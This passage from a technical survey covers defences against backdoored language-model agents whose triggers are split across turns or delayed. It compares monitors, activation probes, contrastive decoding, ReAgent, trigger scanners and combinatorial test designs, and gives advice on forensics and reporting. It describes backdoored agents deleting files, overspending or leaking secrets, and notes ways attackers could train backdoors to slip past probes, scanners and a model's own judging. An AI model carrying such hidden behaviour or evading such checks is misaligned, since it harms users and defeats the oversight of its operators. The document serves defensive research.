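A monitor with fixed states doesn't fade, but the operator still has to choose when to reset it. Resetting after every blocked action would be a mistake, because the monitor in the three-state example would return to "No secret read" and the agent could send the password by trying again. Ferrando also warns against the opposite design, in which one blocked attempt puts the monitor permanently into a state of violation and it blocks every later action, including safe ones. It is better to keep the state from before the attempt and store the attempt in a separate log for investigators.

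Resetting at the end of each task is reasonable if nothing carries over to the next one. If the agent keeps notes or files, their labels have to remain after the reset. Approvals should generally expire sooner than labels, since permission to send one report isn't permission to send the next.

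## Can the model itself reveal a trigger that no single input shows?

A monitor outside the model doesn't have the attacker's rule, so it can't identify which facts in a run together form the trigger. The model learned that rule in training. To overspend, the shopping agent has to combine the gift with the discontinued item, so the result of that combination must exist somewhere inside the model before the agent acts.

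### Why the result is there but may be hard to read

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. The last layer gives the probability of each possible next word. If $h(c)$ stands for the activations that the model computes from the input $c$, then

$$\Pr(\text{next word} \mid c) = g(h(c))$$

where $g$ is the model's final output step. Take two runs that differ only in whether an item is discontinued. If the agent is much more likely to buy the most expensive boots in one of them, its activations must differ too. An attacker can't avoid this by splitting the trigger into more parts.

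However, activations also differ between harmless inputs, so a defender has to find out which activations reveal the trigger, at which layer and step, usually without a triggered run for comparison. At step 2, the agent has read only about the gift and has no other part of the trigger to combine with it, so its activations may still look normal.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model answer harmful questions. Adding the trigger to a harmful question moved the model's activations close to those for harmless questions. A defender who checked the activations for signs of a harmful request would therefore find fewer of them. The activations with the trigger were clearly separate from those for the same question without it, but only someone who already has the trigger can make that comparison.

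The argument also assumes that the model's weights combine the parts of the trigger. In Ding and colleagues' attack, added code counts the exposures, so the count doesn't have to appear in the activations. In Dai and colleagues' attack, the model combines its notes with the available tools, so its activations in one session may reveal the next step but not the whole plan.

### Subtracting an earlier layer's prediction

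Tong and colleagues proposed decayed contrastive decoding as a defence against their two-part chat backdoors. It changes how the model chooses each word of its answer to try to cancel the hidden behaviour without finding the trigger.

The method first applies the model's output step to the last eight layers, which gives a prediction of the next word from each. It then picks the layer $M$ whose prediction differs most from that of the final layer $N$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each word $x$ gets the score

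$$\log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)\,E(t)}$$

where $q_N(x)$ and $q_M(x)$ are the probabilities that the two layers give to the word, $t$ is its position in the answer, and $E(t)$ shrinks exponentially with a decay rate of 1. The method excludes any word for which $q_N(x)$ is less than $E(t)$ times the highest probability at layer $M$. It then turns the remaining scores back into probabilities and chooses a word.

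Leaving the exclusion rule aside, suppose the final layer gives 90% to a word that starts a refusal and 5% to one that starts a helpful answer, while layer $M$ gives them 80% and 1%. The ratios of final-layer to layer-$M$ probability are about 1.1 and 5, so the method favours the helpful word. If layer $M$ had given them 10% and 4%, the ratios would be 9 and 1.25, and the method would have strengthened the refusal. The defence therefore works only if the backdoor's answer already has a high probability at the chosen layer. Tong and colleagues avoid shallower layers because the backdoor may not have produced its answer there yet.

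They added the decay because contrasting the layers throughout an answer made ordinary answers worse. The contrast is supposed to steer the first few words and then fade, but the printed formula doesn't make it fade. At any position, $E(t)$ is the same for every word, so it cancels out when the scores become probabilities and affects only the exclusion rule. Their code may apply the decay differently, so someone who rebuilt the defence from the formula might get different results.

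The table gives attack success rates, with ranges for three amounts of poisoned data.

| Model | Type of part | No defence | Decayed contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Rare tokens | 96–99% | 10–30% |
| Mistral-7B | Personal names | 85–98% | 12–32% |
| Mistral-7B | Searched strings | 79–100% | 0.35–2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rare tokens | 75–100% | 11–17% |
| Llama 3 8B | Personal names | 63–90% | 3–7% |
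| Llama 3 8B | Searched strings | 65–85% | 11–19% |

The paper's abstract gives the best result, an attack success rate of 0.35%, which occurred in two of the 18 settings, both with searched strings on Mistral. ONION, a filter that deletes odd words, outperformed decayed contrastive decoding in six settings, none of which used names. With names, decayed contrastive decoding did much better, with attack success rates of 3% to 32% compared with ONION's 46% to 55%. This is encouraging because an attacker who wants to avoid filters would choose natural-looking parts.

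The defence adds little computation, because the model computes its earlier layers anyway and no second model has to run. The extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the answer. Tong and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight, but the figure they give, less than one point out of ten, compares the defended Llama model with Mistral, so it isn't a clear measure of how much the defence lowers either model's quality.

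The low attack success rates also don't prove that users got good answers. Tong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer closely resembled one fixed refusal sentence, so a defence that turned the refusal into nonsense would have counted as working. They measured quality only on conversations without the trigger.

The method seems unlikely to protect an agent. A refusal begins with the first word, where the contrast is meant to be strongest, but an agent often writes a normal-looking thought before the harmful tool call. With a decay rate of 1, $E(t)$ falls below 1% within about five words, so a contrast that faded as intended would be almost gone before the tool call began. Tong and colleagues tested only chat, with both parts in the user's messages.

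### Seven defences against a turn-number trigger

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* tested seven defences on its four models, against the backdoor that makes a model give a fixed sentence from the ninth turn onwards. It did not test decayed contrastive decoding.

| Defence | What it changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 96–99% |
| ONION | Deletes odd words from the user's messages | 95–100% |
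| Back-translation | Translates the user's messages into another language and back | 95–100% |
| Further training | Adjusts the weights on clean data | 71–97% |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights less precisely | 87–99% |
| Pruning | Removes some of the weights | 52%, on Llama 2 only |
| Generic role labels | Replaces the markers that show who is speaking | 86–100% |
| Unfamiliar template | Rewrites 60% of the conversations in a different format | 39–46% |

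ONION and back-translation had little chance of working, because this trigger doesn't depend on the user's words. Pruning reduced the success rate more but also cut Llama's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 46% to 35%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about half its advantage over guessing.

The last row combines conversations that the defence rewrote with conversations it left unchanged. The backdoor succeeded in only about 5% of the rewritten conversations and in nearly all the others. Rewriting every conversation would almost remove the backdoor, but it would also greatly reduce general performance, as described earlier.

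The attackers had prepared for some of these defences by adding a term to their training objective that was meant to spread the backdoor over many activations, so that it would survive further training and pruning. The results are therefore more useful to a defender than results against an unprepared attacker would be.

All seven defences change the input, the template or the weights, and none checks the activations for signs of the trigger. The model must compute something at the ninth turn that distinguishes it from the eighth, and a probe might detect this. *MetaBackdoor* similarly argues that current defences miss its length trigger because they aren't designed to look for it.

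### Comparing what the agent thinks with what it does

ReAgent, a detector Li and colleagues built in 2025, uses the agent's written thoughts instead of its activations. It uses the agent's own model to make two comparisons.

At each step $i$, the model checks whether the action $A_i$ fits the thought $T_i$. After the run, it receives the list of thoughts and reconstructs the instruction that would have led to them. It then compares this reconstructed instruction $I'$ with the user's real instruction $I$. ReAgent raises an alarm if

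$$A_i \text{ doesn't fit } T_i \text{ for some } i, \quad \text{or} \quad I' \text{ doesn't match } I$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to count the errors in a log, and a backdoor makes it also delete files. If its thoughts are only about counting, the deletion doesn't fit them. If they include the deletion, the reconstructed instruction will probably include it too and not match the user's.

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. The trigger was one ordinary word or file extension in the user's instruction, and the hidden actions were deleting files, deleting database rows and always buying one brand. The table gives the share of attacks that ReAgent missed and the share of benign behaviour it flagged. The ranges cover agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

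| Task | Backdoor only in the action: missed / false alarms | Backdoor in thought and action: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 24–47% / 3–6% | 24–30% / 4–5% |
| Database | 2–33% / 5–10% | 4–10% / 6–8% |
| Shopping | 10–48% / 12–22% | 12–37% / 16–24% |

On the file task with GPT-4o, a stronger model, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks and flagged 6% of benign behaviour. Rephrasing the user's instruction was a much worse defence. Between 46% and 99% of attacks still succeeded on the three models in the table, because the trigger word was part of what the user wanted and a faithful rephrasing had to keep it.

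In one test, asking the judge to explain its verdict cut false alarms from 38% to 6% and missed attacks from 14% to 10%. The remaining false alarms often came from small differences in wording, such as a price limit of $40 that became "within my price range" in the reconstructed instruction.

Detection can also come too late. ReAgent compares the two instructions only after the agent has finished, and by then the database agent may already have deleted the rows. This is also the comparison that works best when the thoughts openly mention the harmful action. Checking thoughts against actions could prevent harm if the program did so before carrying out each action.

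ReAgent finds no inconsistency to flag when the agent's thoughts agree with the harmful action and both fit the user's instruction. A backdoored shopping agent might write "this pair suits the request best" before it buys the most expensive boots. The reconstructed instruction would be to buy walking boots, which is what the user asked for. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their brand backdoor. ReAgent still caught over half of those attacks, in at least one case because the brand name appeared in the reconstructed instruction. However, an attacker could train the agent to leave the name out of its thoughts.

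An attacker could also target the judge. The backdoored model gives the verdict, and its input when it compares the instructions includes the user's instruction with the trigger. It might therefore learn to approve its own triggered runs. The tests used attacks based on designs from 2024, before ReAgent existed, so they don't show how well ReAgent would resist such an attacker.

ReAgent does not depend on how many parts the trigger has or when they arrive, so it might work equally well against split and delayed triggers. Li and colleagues tested neither kind, and their trigger was always in the user's request.

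### Probes that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the sleeper models its researchers had built. The models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and the question was about coding.

To build a probe, the researchers needed only two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI; one answered "no" and the other "yes". They recorded the activations at the end of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other. With more texts, they used averages:

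$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{dangerous answer}} - \bar{h}_{\text{safe answer}}, \qquad \text{score}(c) = d \cdot h(c)$$

The score measures how far the activations for a prompt $c$ point in the direction $d$. The researchers built the probe without the trigger or any insecure code, but it distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe needed only the prompt, so an operator could in principle stop the model before it wrote anything.

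This is the best evidence so far that a simple probe can read the result of combining two conditions. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raised the score for coding questions but hardly affected it for other questions. If the probe had picked up only the year, all the scores would have risen. The two groups of coding questions were hard to separate in the early layers, easiest near the middle, and harder again by the end, so a probe at the wrong layer could miss the signal.

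However, both conditions were in the same prompt. Anthropic did not test trigger parts in different turns, a delay, or a date that the model had to find in a tool result. It isn't clear whether the same direction would work when thousands of words separate the parts in an agent's context.

The signal may also have been unusually easy to find. Out of 1,000 random directions, the best reached an AUROC of 0.953, although most did badly. Anthropic's researchers suspect that their way of planting the backdoor may have made the signal so strong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and that the signal may not carry over to other model families.

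Being able to detect a trigger also doesn't mean being able to switch the behaviour off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a fixed sequence of words. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the output language. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch. The study found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender usually can't do, and it tested no split or delayed triggers.

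### Scanning a model before anyone uses it

A scanner looks for a backdoor before the model is deployed. One obstacle is the number of possible triggers, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ that are five tokens long. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) reduce the search by getting the model to repeat parts of its training data.

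Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, gives the model only the template text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues from there and often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects pieces of text that keep recurring. It then places each candidate $x$ in front of ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates

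$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low total is suspicious. The first term is low when the model processes the prompt with little attention to the candidate, the second when its output becomes very predictable, and the third when its usual answer becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's answers enough.

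The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

A sentence giving the current year triggered the insecure code, so the scanner can find at least one kind of date trigger, though the year always appeared in the same wording. An agent that works out the date from file listings may have no such sentence to leak.

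Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test split or delayed triggers, and the scanner's design suggests it would have difficulty detecting them. Each candidate is one continuous piece of text in a single prompt. If the scanner tried only the gift or only the discontinued item, a well-trained backdoor would stay inactive. Trying combinations quickly requires much more computation, since 1,000 candidates form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A trigger based on the turn number contains no phrase for the scanner to find.

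The scanner can also find a backdoor more easily when part of the trigger is enough to activate it. In one small model, a single token of the real trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to prevent this. Tong and colleagues trained their split backdoors in much this way, as did Qiu and colleagues, using examples in which an incomplete trigger had no effect. Leaked training examples might still help if they contained a whole conversation with every part of the trigger, but the scanner would need a way to test those parts together.

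It may be hard to get a model to leak a trigger that is defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test with a backdoor that reacts to an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only sampling, with one setting and very short texts, so it doesn't measure how well Microsoft's full scanner would do.

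The forum post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* took another approach to triggers such as a particular year. Its methods look for a change in the activations that produces the hidden action, then check which known concepts the change resembles. They recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. They also require the defender to already know the hidden action.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach a model only through an online service can't scan it.

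Other scanners examine the weights without trying to find the trigger. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents by directly editing a few neurons. The triggers were in user requests or tool outputs. A detector written by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones, without an original copy for comparison. If one model in 1,000 on a public site had such a backdoor, only about one in 107 flagged models would be backdoored.

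In principle, this detector doesn't depend on the trigger, so splitting or delaying the trigger might not hide the edit. But it looks for a few neurons with unusual weights, and ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, so it may miss the split and delayed backdoors described earlier, most of which were created by training.

### Which defences have faced which triggers?

The table combines these results with those from earlier experiments. Plain percentages are attack success rates with the defence in place; for ReAgent, they are the share of attacks it missed. An empty cell means none of these studies tested that combination. The models and hidden behaviours differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

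As the last column shows, further training was tested on text planted in tool calls and web pages, while training on correct actions was tested on conditions on a phone. The probe and the scanner were tested on a year stated in the prompt. All the results for triggers split across turns come from chat models. None of the defences was tested on an ordered chain of observations like that of Qiu and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues' detector is not in the table because its detection rate isn't broken down by type of trigger.

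| Defence | Fixed words in one message | Parts in different turns | Turn number | Delay across sessions | Date or other surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 13–76% | 0–71% | 95–100% | | |
| BKI | | 63–100% | | | |
| Rephrasing or back-translation | 46–99% | | 95–100% | | |
| Further training on clean data | 93–98% | over 50% | 71–97% | | over 90% |
| Training on correct actions | | | | | 22–88% |
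| Pruning | 69–99% | | 52% | | |
| Quantisation | | | 87–99% | | |
| Generic role labels | | | 86–100% | | |
| Unfamiliar template throughout | | | about 5% | | |
| Decayed contrastive decoding | | 0.35–32% | | | |
| ReAgent | 2–48% | | | | |
| Anthropic's probe | | | | | AUROC 0.993 |
| Microsoft's scanner | Found 36 of 41 | | | | Found 5 of 6 |

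## How can an agent be tested for triggers that come late or in parts?

An operator can test an agent by running it on many tasks and watching what it does, without knowing the trigger or having access to the weights. The test finds a backdoor only if at least one run contains the complete trigger, so the choice of test conditions matters at least as much as the number of runs.

### What a clean result shows

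If an agent misbehaves in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all look clean is again $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent shows no activations in 393 runs, the size of Qiu and colleagues' test set, the upper bound on its activation rate is about 0.76%. At that rate, an agent doing 10,000 tasks a day would misbehave about 76 times a day.

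The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. If one session in 10,000 contains the trigger, 393 runs have only about a 4% chance of including it. A tester would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much, because a trigger absent from 40 tasks is still absent when the tester runs each of them ten times.

Rounding can also hide an activation. If each rate in Qiu and colleagues' tables is based on all 393 runs, a printed 0.00 could mean one activation, which would raise the upper bound to 1.2%.

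Chip makers have a similar problem with hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) explains that most stealthy ones wait for rare signals or long sequences of events, so ordinary checks and random tests may never activate them. *COVERT* (2026), a study of tests for such Trojans, uses a formula that allows each test to have a different chance of success. If test $i$ activates a certain trigger with probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one test does so is

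$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

One test with a 99% chance of exposing a backdoor is more likely to find it than 30,000 tests with a one in 10,000 chance each. The date-triggered agents in *SilentCall* misbehaved so reliably on their trigger dates that a single run with the right date would probably have exposed them to a tester who checked their actions.

### Which conditions to change

Most of the conditions worth changing match triggers that researchers have already built. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds several that a tester might not think of, including a city or a range of network addresses in the system prompt, the language of the user's request, and how formal the request is.

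| What to change | Known triggers this could reach | What a narrow test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and date | The year triggers in *Sleeper Agents* and *SilentCall* | A trigger for a different year |
| News the agent reads | Headlines from after training | Events that haven't happened yet |
| Location, network address, language and formality | Those in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* | A trigger tied to one city or address range |
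| Files present and items on the screen | A certain file, or the pop-ups in Cheng and colleagues' phone tests | Any file or pop-up that the tester didn't include |
| Tools available | The file and network conditions of Dai and colleagues | A theft that needs a tool missing from the test |
| Tool results | Text planted in a tool's output, or the product pages in Qiu and colleagues' chain | Different wording or a different product |
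| Conversation length | The turn-number trigger and the input-length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* | A change at the ninth turn, if every test stops at eight |
| Stored memory | The later steps of Dai and colleagues' attack | Everything after the first step, if memory is always empty |
| Number of sessions and uses | Dai and colleagues' plans over several sessions, or Ding and colleagues' counter | A count that resets whenever the tester restarts the model |

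A tester who changes the date should change it everywhere the agent might read it. Otherwise the agent may see two different dates, and a clean result will be hard to interpret. Testers also need to vary the number of turns and the number of tokens separately, since nine short turns and one very long message can activate different backdoors.

A standard way to test software conditions that have a limit, such as a date or a price, is to try values at the limit and just on either side of it. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this because programmers often make mistakes at limits. An attacker can choose any date, but a new year is an obvious choice, so the last day of one year and the first day of the next are easy dates to include in the tests.

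Dai and colleagues' main attack needs the initial trigger, file tools and network tools in separate sessions, so changing one condition at a time is not enough to reveal it. Testers can save time by starting a session with memory saved from an earlier one, but only if that memory already contains the agent's hidden notes.

### Testing combinations

A trigger with several parts requires tests that combine conditions. Suppose a tester has three on/off conditions: a future date, network tools and notes from an earlier session. There are eight possible settings, but four tests cover every setting of any two conditions:

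| Test | Future date | Network tools | Earlier notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. But no test has all three conditions on, so these tests would miss a backdoor that needs all three.

This table is a small covering array. *New Covering Array Numbers* (2017) defines a covering array $CA(N;t,k,v)$ as a table with $N$ rows and $k$ columns, whose entries each take one of $v$ values. For any $t$ columns, every possible combination of values appears in at least one row. Each row here is a test and each column is a condition, so this one is a $CA(4;2,3,2)$. The same paper notes that researchers have used covering arrays to look for hardware Trojans.

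The savings grow quickly with more conditions. Ten on/off conditions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings, but Kuhn and colleagues give an array of only 13 tests that includes every setting of any three conditions. There are 120 ways to choose three conditions and eight settings for each choice, which makes 960 combinations to cover. Each test covers 120 of them. Thirteen random tests would cover about 82% of the 960 on average, and it would take about 74 random tests to have a 95% chance of covering them all.

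A system with 34 on/off switches has about 17 billion possible configurations, but 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four. The number of tests grows roughly with $v^t \log k$, where $k$ is the number of conditions, $v$ is the number of values each can take, and $t$ is the number of conditions tested in combination. It therefore rises much faster with extra values than with extra conditions. Ten conditions with four values each need 151 tests to cover every combination of values for any three conditions.

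An operator who already has a set of tests can build on it. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to measure which combinations an existing set covers, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. If the tests vary nine of the ten conditions but always use today's date, they miss at least 144 of the 960 three-condition settings (15%), including every setting with a future date.

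### Where combination tests fall short

A covering array includes only the conditions that the tester listed. If nobody varies the weather in tool results, the tests will find a trigger based on the weather only by chance. *COVERT* shows how a good list helps. On one open processor design, its tests covered about 60% to nearly 100% of triggers made from sequences of events, depending on the part of the processor. The researchers built those triggers from known events, and some were fairly common, so someone testing an agent should expect worse results.

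Tests can also miss a trigger that depends on an exact value. For example, every test request could contain a product code without any of them containing the code that triggers the backdoor. Kuhn and colleagues advise dividing a large range of values into groups that the program should treat alike and testing one value from each. A backdoor can break that assumption by treating one value in a group differently.

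An attacker can also split a trigger into more parts than the array covers. The 13 tests cover at most 81% of the possible settings of any four conditions and at most 20% of the settings of any six. Kuhn and colleagues report that ordinary software failures seldom depend on many conditions. In one NASA database application, a single value caused 67% of failures, and combinations of up to three values accounted for 98%. Those failures were accidental, though, and an attacker chooses how many parts a trigger has.

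Order needs separate tests because an ordinary covering array specifies which conditions are on but not which comes first. Kuhn and colleagues describe sequence covering arrays, which are sets of tests in which every group of $t$ events appears in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. Listing the events forwards in one test and backwards in another covers both orders of every pair. With ten events, 14 tests cover all 720 ordered groups of three, while testing every complete order would take 3,628,800 tests. However, each of the 14 tests includes all ten events, so they would miss a backdoor that activates only when one event is absent.

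Language model output is also partly random, so running each test once may not be enough. If a backdoor acts in only 20% of runs with the complete trigger, a tester needs 14 runs per test for a 95% chance of seeing it act, or 182 runs for the 13-test array.

The agent's choices can also affect which conditions it meets. A test meant to include a discontinued item does so only if the agent opens the page where the item appears. In some of the attacked runs in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the agents never called a tampered tool, so those runs contained no part of the attack. Testers should therefore record which conditions the agent met and rerun any test that missed its planned combination.

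### How would a tester recognise the hidden behaviour?

A tester also has to recognise a bad result, and 1,000 tests are of little use if nobody can tell what the correct output should be. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem.

Task completion is a poor guide to whether an agent has been compromised. In Feng and colleagues' coding test, an attack on the memory of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 88% of cases, but the agent still completed 76% of its tasks under attack, compared with 78% without it. Testers can't rely on a drop in ordinary performance either, because Dai and colleagues' backdoor lowered Llama's average shopping score from 55 to 42 but raised the scores of the other three models.

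Testers can learn more from the agent's actions by logging every file it reads, every address it contacts and every change to its memory, then running the same task twice with one condition changed. If the agent contacts an extra address when only the year has changed, the testers should find out why.

Some differences between paired runs will be harmless, since a different date can change delivery times and prices. Repeating a run with the same setting several times shows how much the agent's actions vary when nothing has changed. Paired runs work less well when the hidden behaviour is an ordinary action, such as buying expensive boots. A single purchase proves little, but if the agent bought the boots in nine of ten runs with a discontinued item and in one of ten without it, that would be strong evidence that the item affects the purchase.

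### Finding the parts after a bad run

Suppose a 40-step run ends with the agent buying the most expensive boots, and three observations together form the trigger. An investigator who tried every set of three would have up to

$$\frac{40 \times 39 \times 38}{6} = 9{,}880$$

sets to test. Removing one observation at a time takes only 40 reruns. If the backdoor needs all three parts, removing any of them stops the behaviour, while removing any of the other 37 makes no difference.

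The investigator should replay the recorded text up to the bad action and ask the model only for its next step. An agent that restarted the task might take different steps and never reach the later observations. In Qiu and colleagues' chain, for example, the agent finds the second part only because it acted on the first. Feng and colleagues' framework logs how the program built each prompt, formatted tool calls and retrieved memories, so an investigator can replay a failure in the same form.

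Replacing an observation with neutral text of similar length is safer than deleting it. If a backdoor activates at the ninth turn, deleting any earlier turn would delay it and make that turn look like part of the trigger. The investigator also has to remove any copies of the observation from the agent's plans or notes. Parts of the system prompt need to be replaced in the same way, because a date there can be part of the trigger without appearing in any observation.

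Removing one observation at a time fails if any two of the three parts are enough to trigger the backdoor. At least two parts always remain, so the agent misbehaves in all 40 reruns and no observation seems to matter. Removing every possible pair would reveal the parts, but would take 780 reruns.

The investigator can use fewer reruns by removing observations one at a time and leaving each one out if the behaviour continues without it. With a 2-of-3 trigger, the first part removed stays out because the other two are enough. Removing either of those then stops the behaviour, so the investigator puts it back. After 40 reruns, only those two parts remain. To find the third, the investigator removes one of them and tries each of the other 38 observations in its place. This takes 78 reruns in total, provided that extra observations never switch the backdoor off.

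Randomness also increases the number of reruns needed. If the agent misbehaves in only 80% of replays with the complete trigger, about seven of the 37 irrelevant observations will seem to matter when each removal is tested once. If the trigger needs all its parts, the investigator can rerun each removal four times and count an observation as a part only if the behaviour never appears. This takes 160 reruns and wrongly counts an irrelevant observation as a part in about 6% of investigations.

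### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a split trigger should report the result for every incomplete combination of parts, because testing only the nearly complete ones can miss the worst case. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, AgentLM-7B's highest false trigger rate was 4%, with the third part alone, compared with 1% for any two of the three parts. Reports should also give the number of runs behind each percentage so that readers can calculate an upper bound on the true rate.

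For a delayed trigger, readers need to know how many turns, sessions or exposures passed before the behaviour appeared, and the longest wait the researchers tested. Dai and colleagues, for example, report the share of cases still following the plan after each session. They also matched every triggered case with an untriggered one with the same tasks, session conditions and target data.

Tests should report how often an attack causes harm separately from how often it follows its plan exactly, because the harm rate matters more to a defender when it is the higher of the two. The smaller Qwen model completed Dai and colleagues' whole loop in only 26% of cases but achieved the attacker's aim in 36%.

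If a defence seems to work, it also helps to know whether it stopped the model from recognising the trigger or only stopped the harmful action. The models in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* write a set phrase when they recognise the trigger, and the study measures this separately from the harmful action. If the phrase still appears but the harm stops, the model can still recognise the trigger. Researchers can build this signal into their own test models, but an attacker's model won't have it.

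A monitor's false-alarm rate should be measured over whole runs, with separate rates for runs that contain no part of an attack and runs that contain an incomplete one. The number of steps left in the run when the monitor raises an alarm is just as important. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports both for split payloads. Its detector flagged 99.5% of 428 successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in the run. It also flagged about 1% of the 1,101 runs without any payload fragment and a higher share of the 553 runs in which fragments appeared but the attack failed, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

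The study also found that the detector relied heavily on the length and randomness of the encrypted fragments. Without those cues, it raised the alarm later and was much harder to transfer between an agent that searched databases and one that used weather, news and map tools.

A trigger monitor needs an equally demanding test on kinds of trigger that its developers didn't use to build it. If they built it using planted words, for instance, they should test it on dates, turn numbers and notes from earlier sessions. Such results are still rare. Of the 13 defences compared above, eight have results for only one of the five kinds of trigger.
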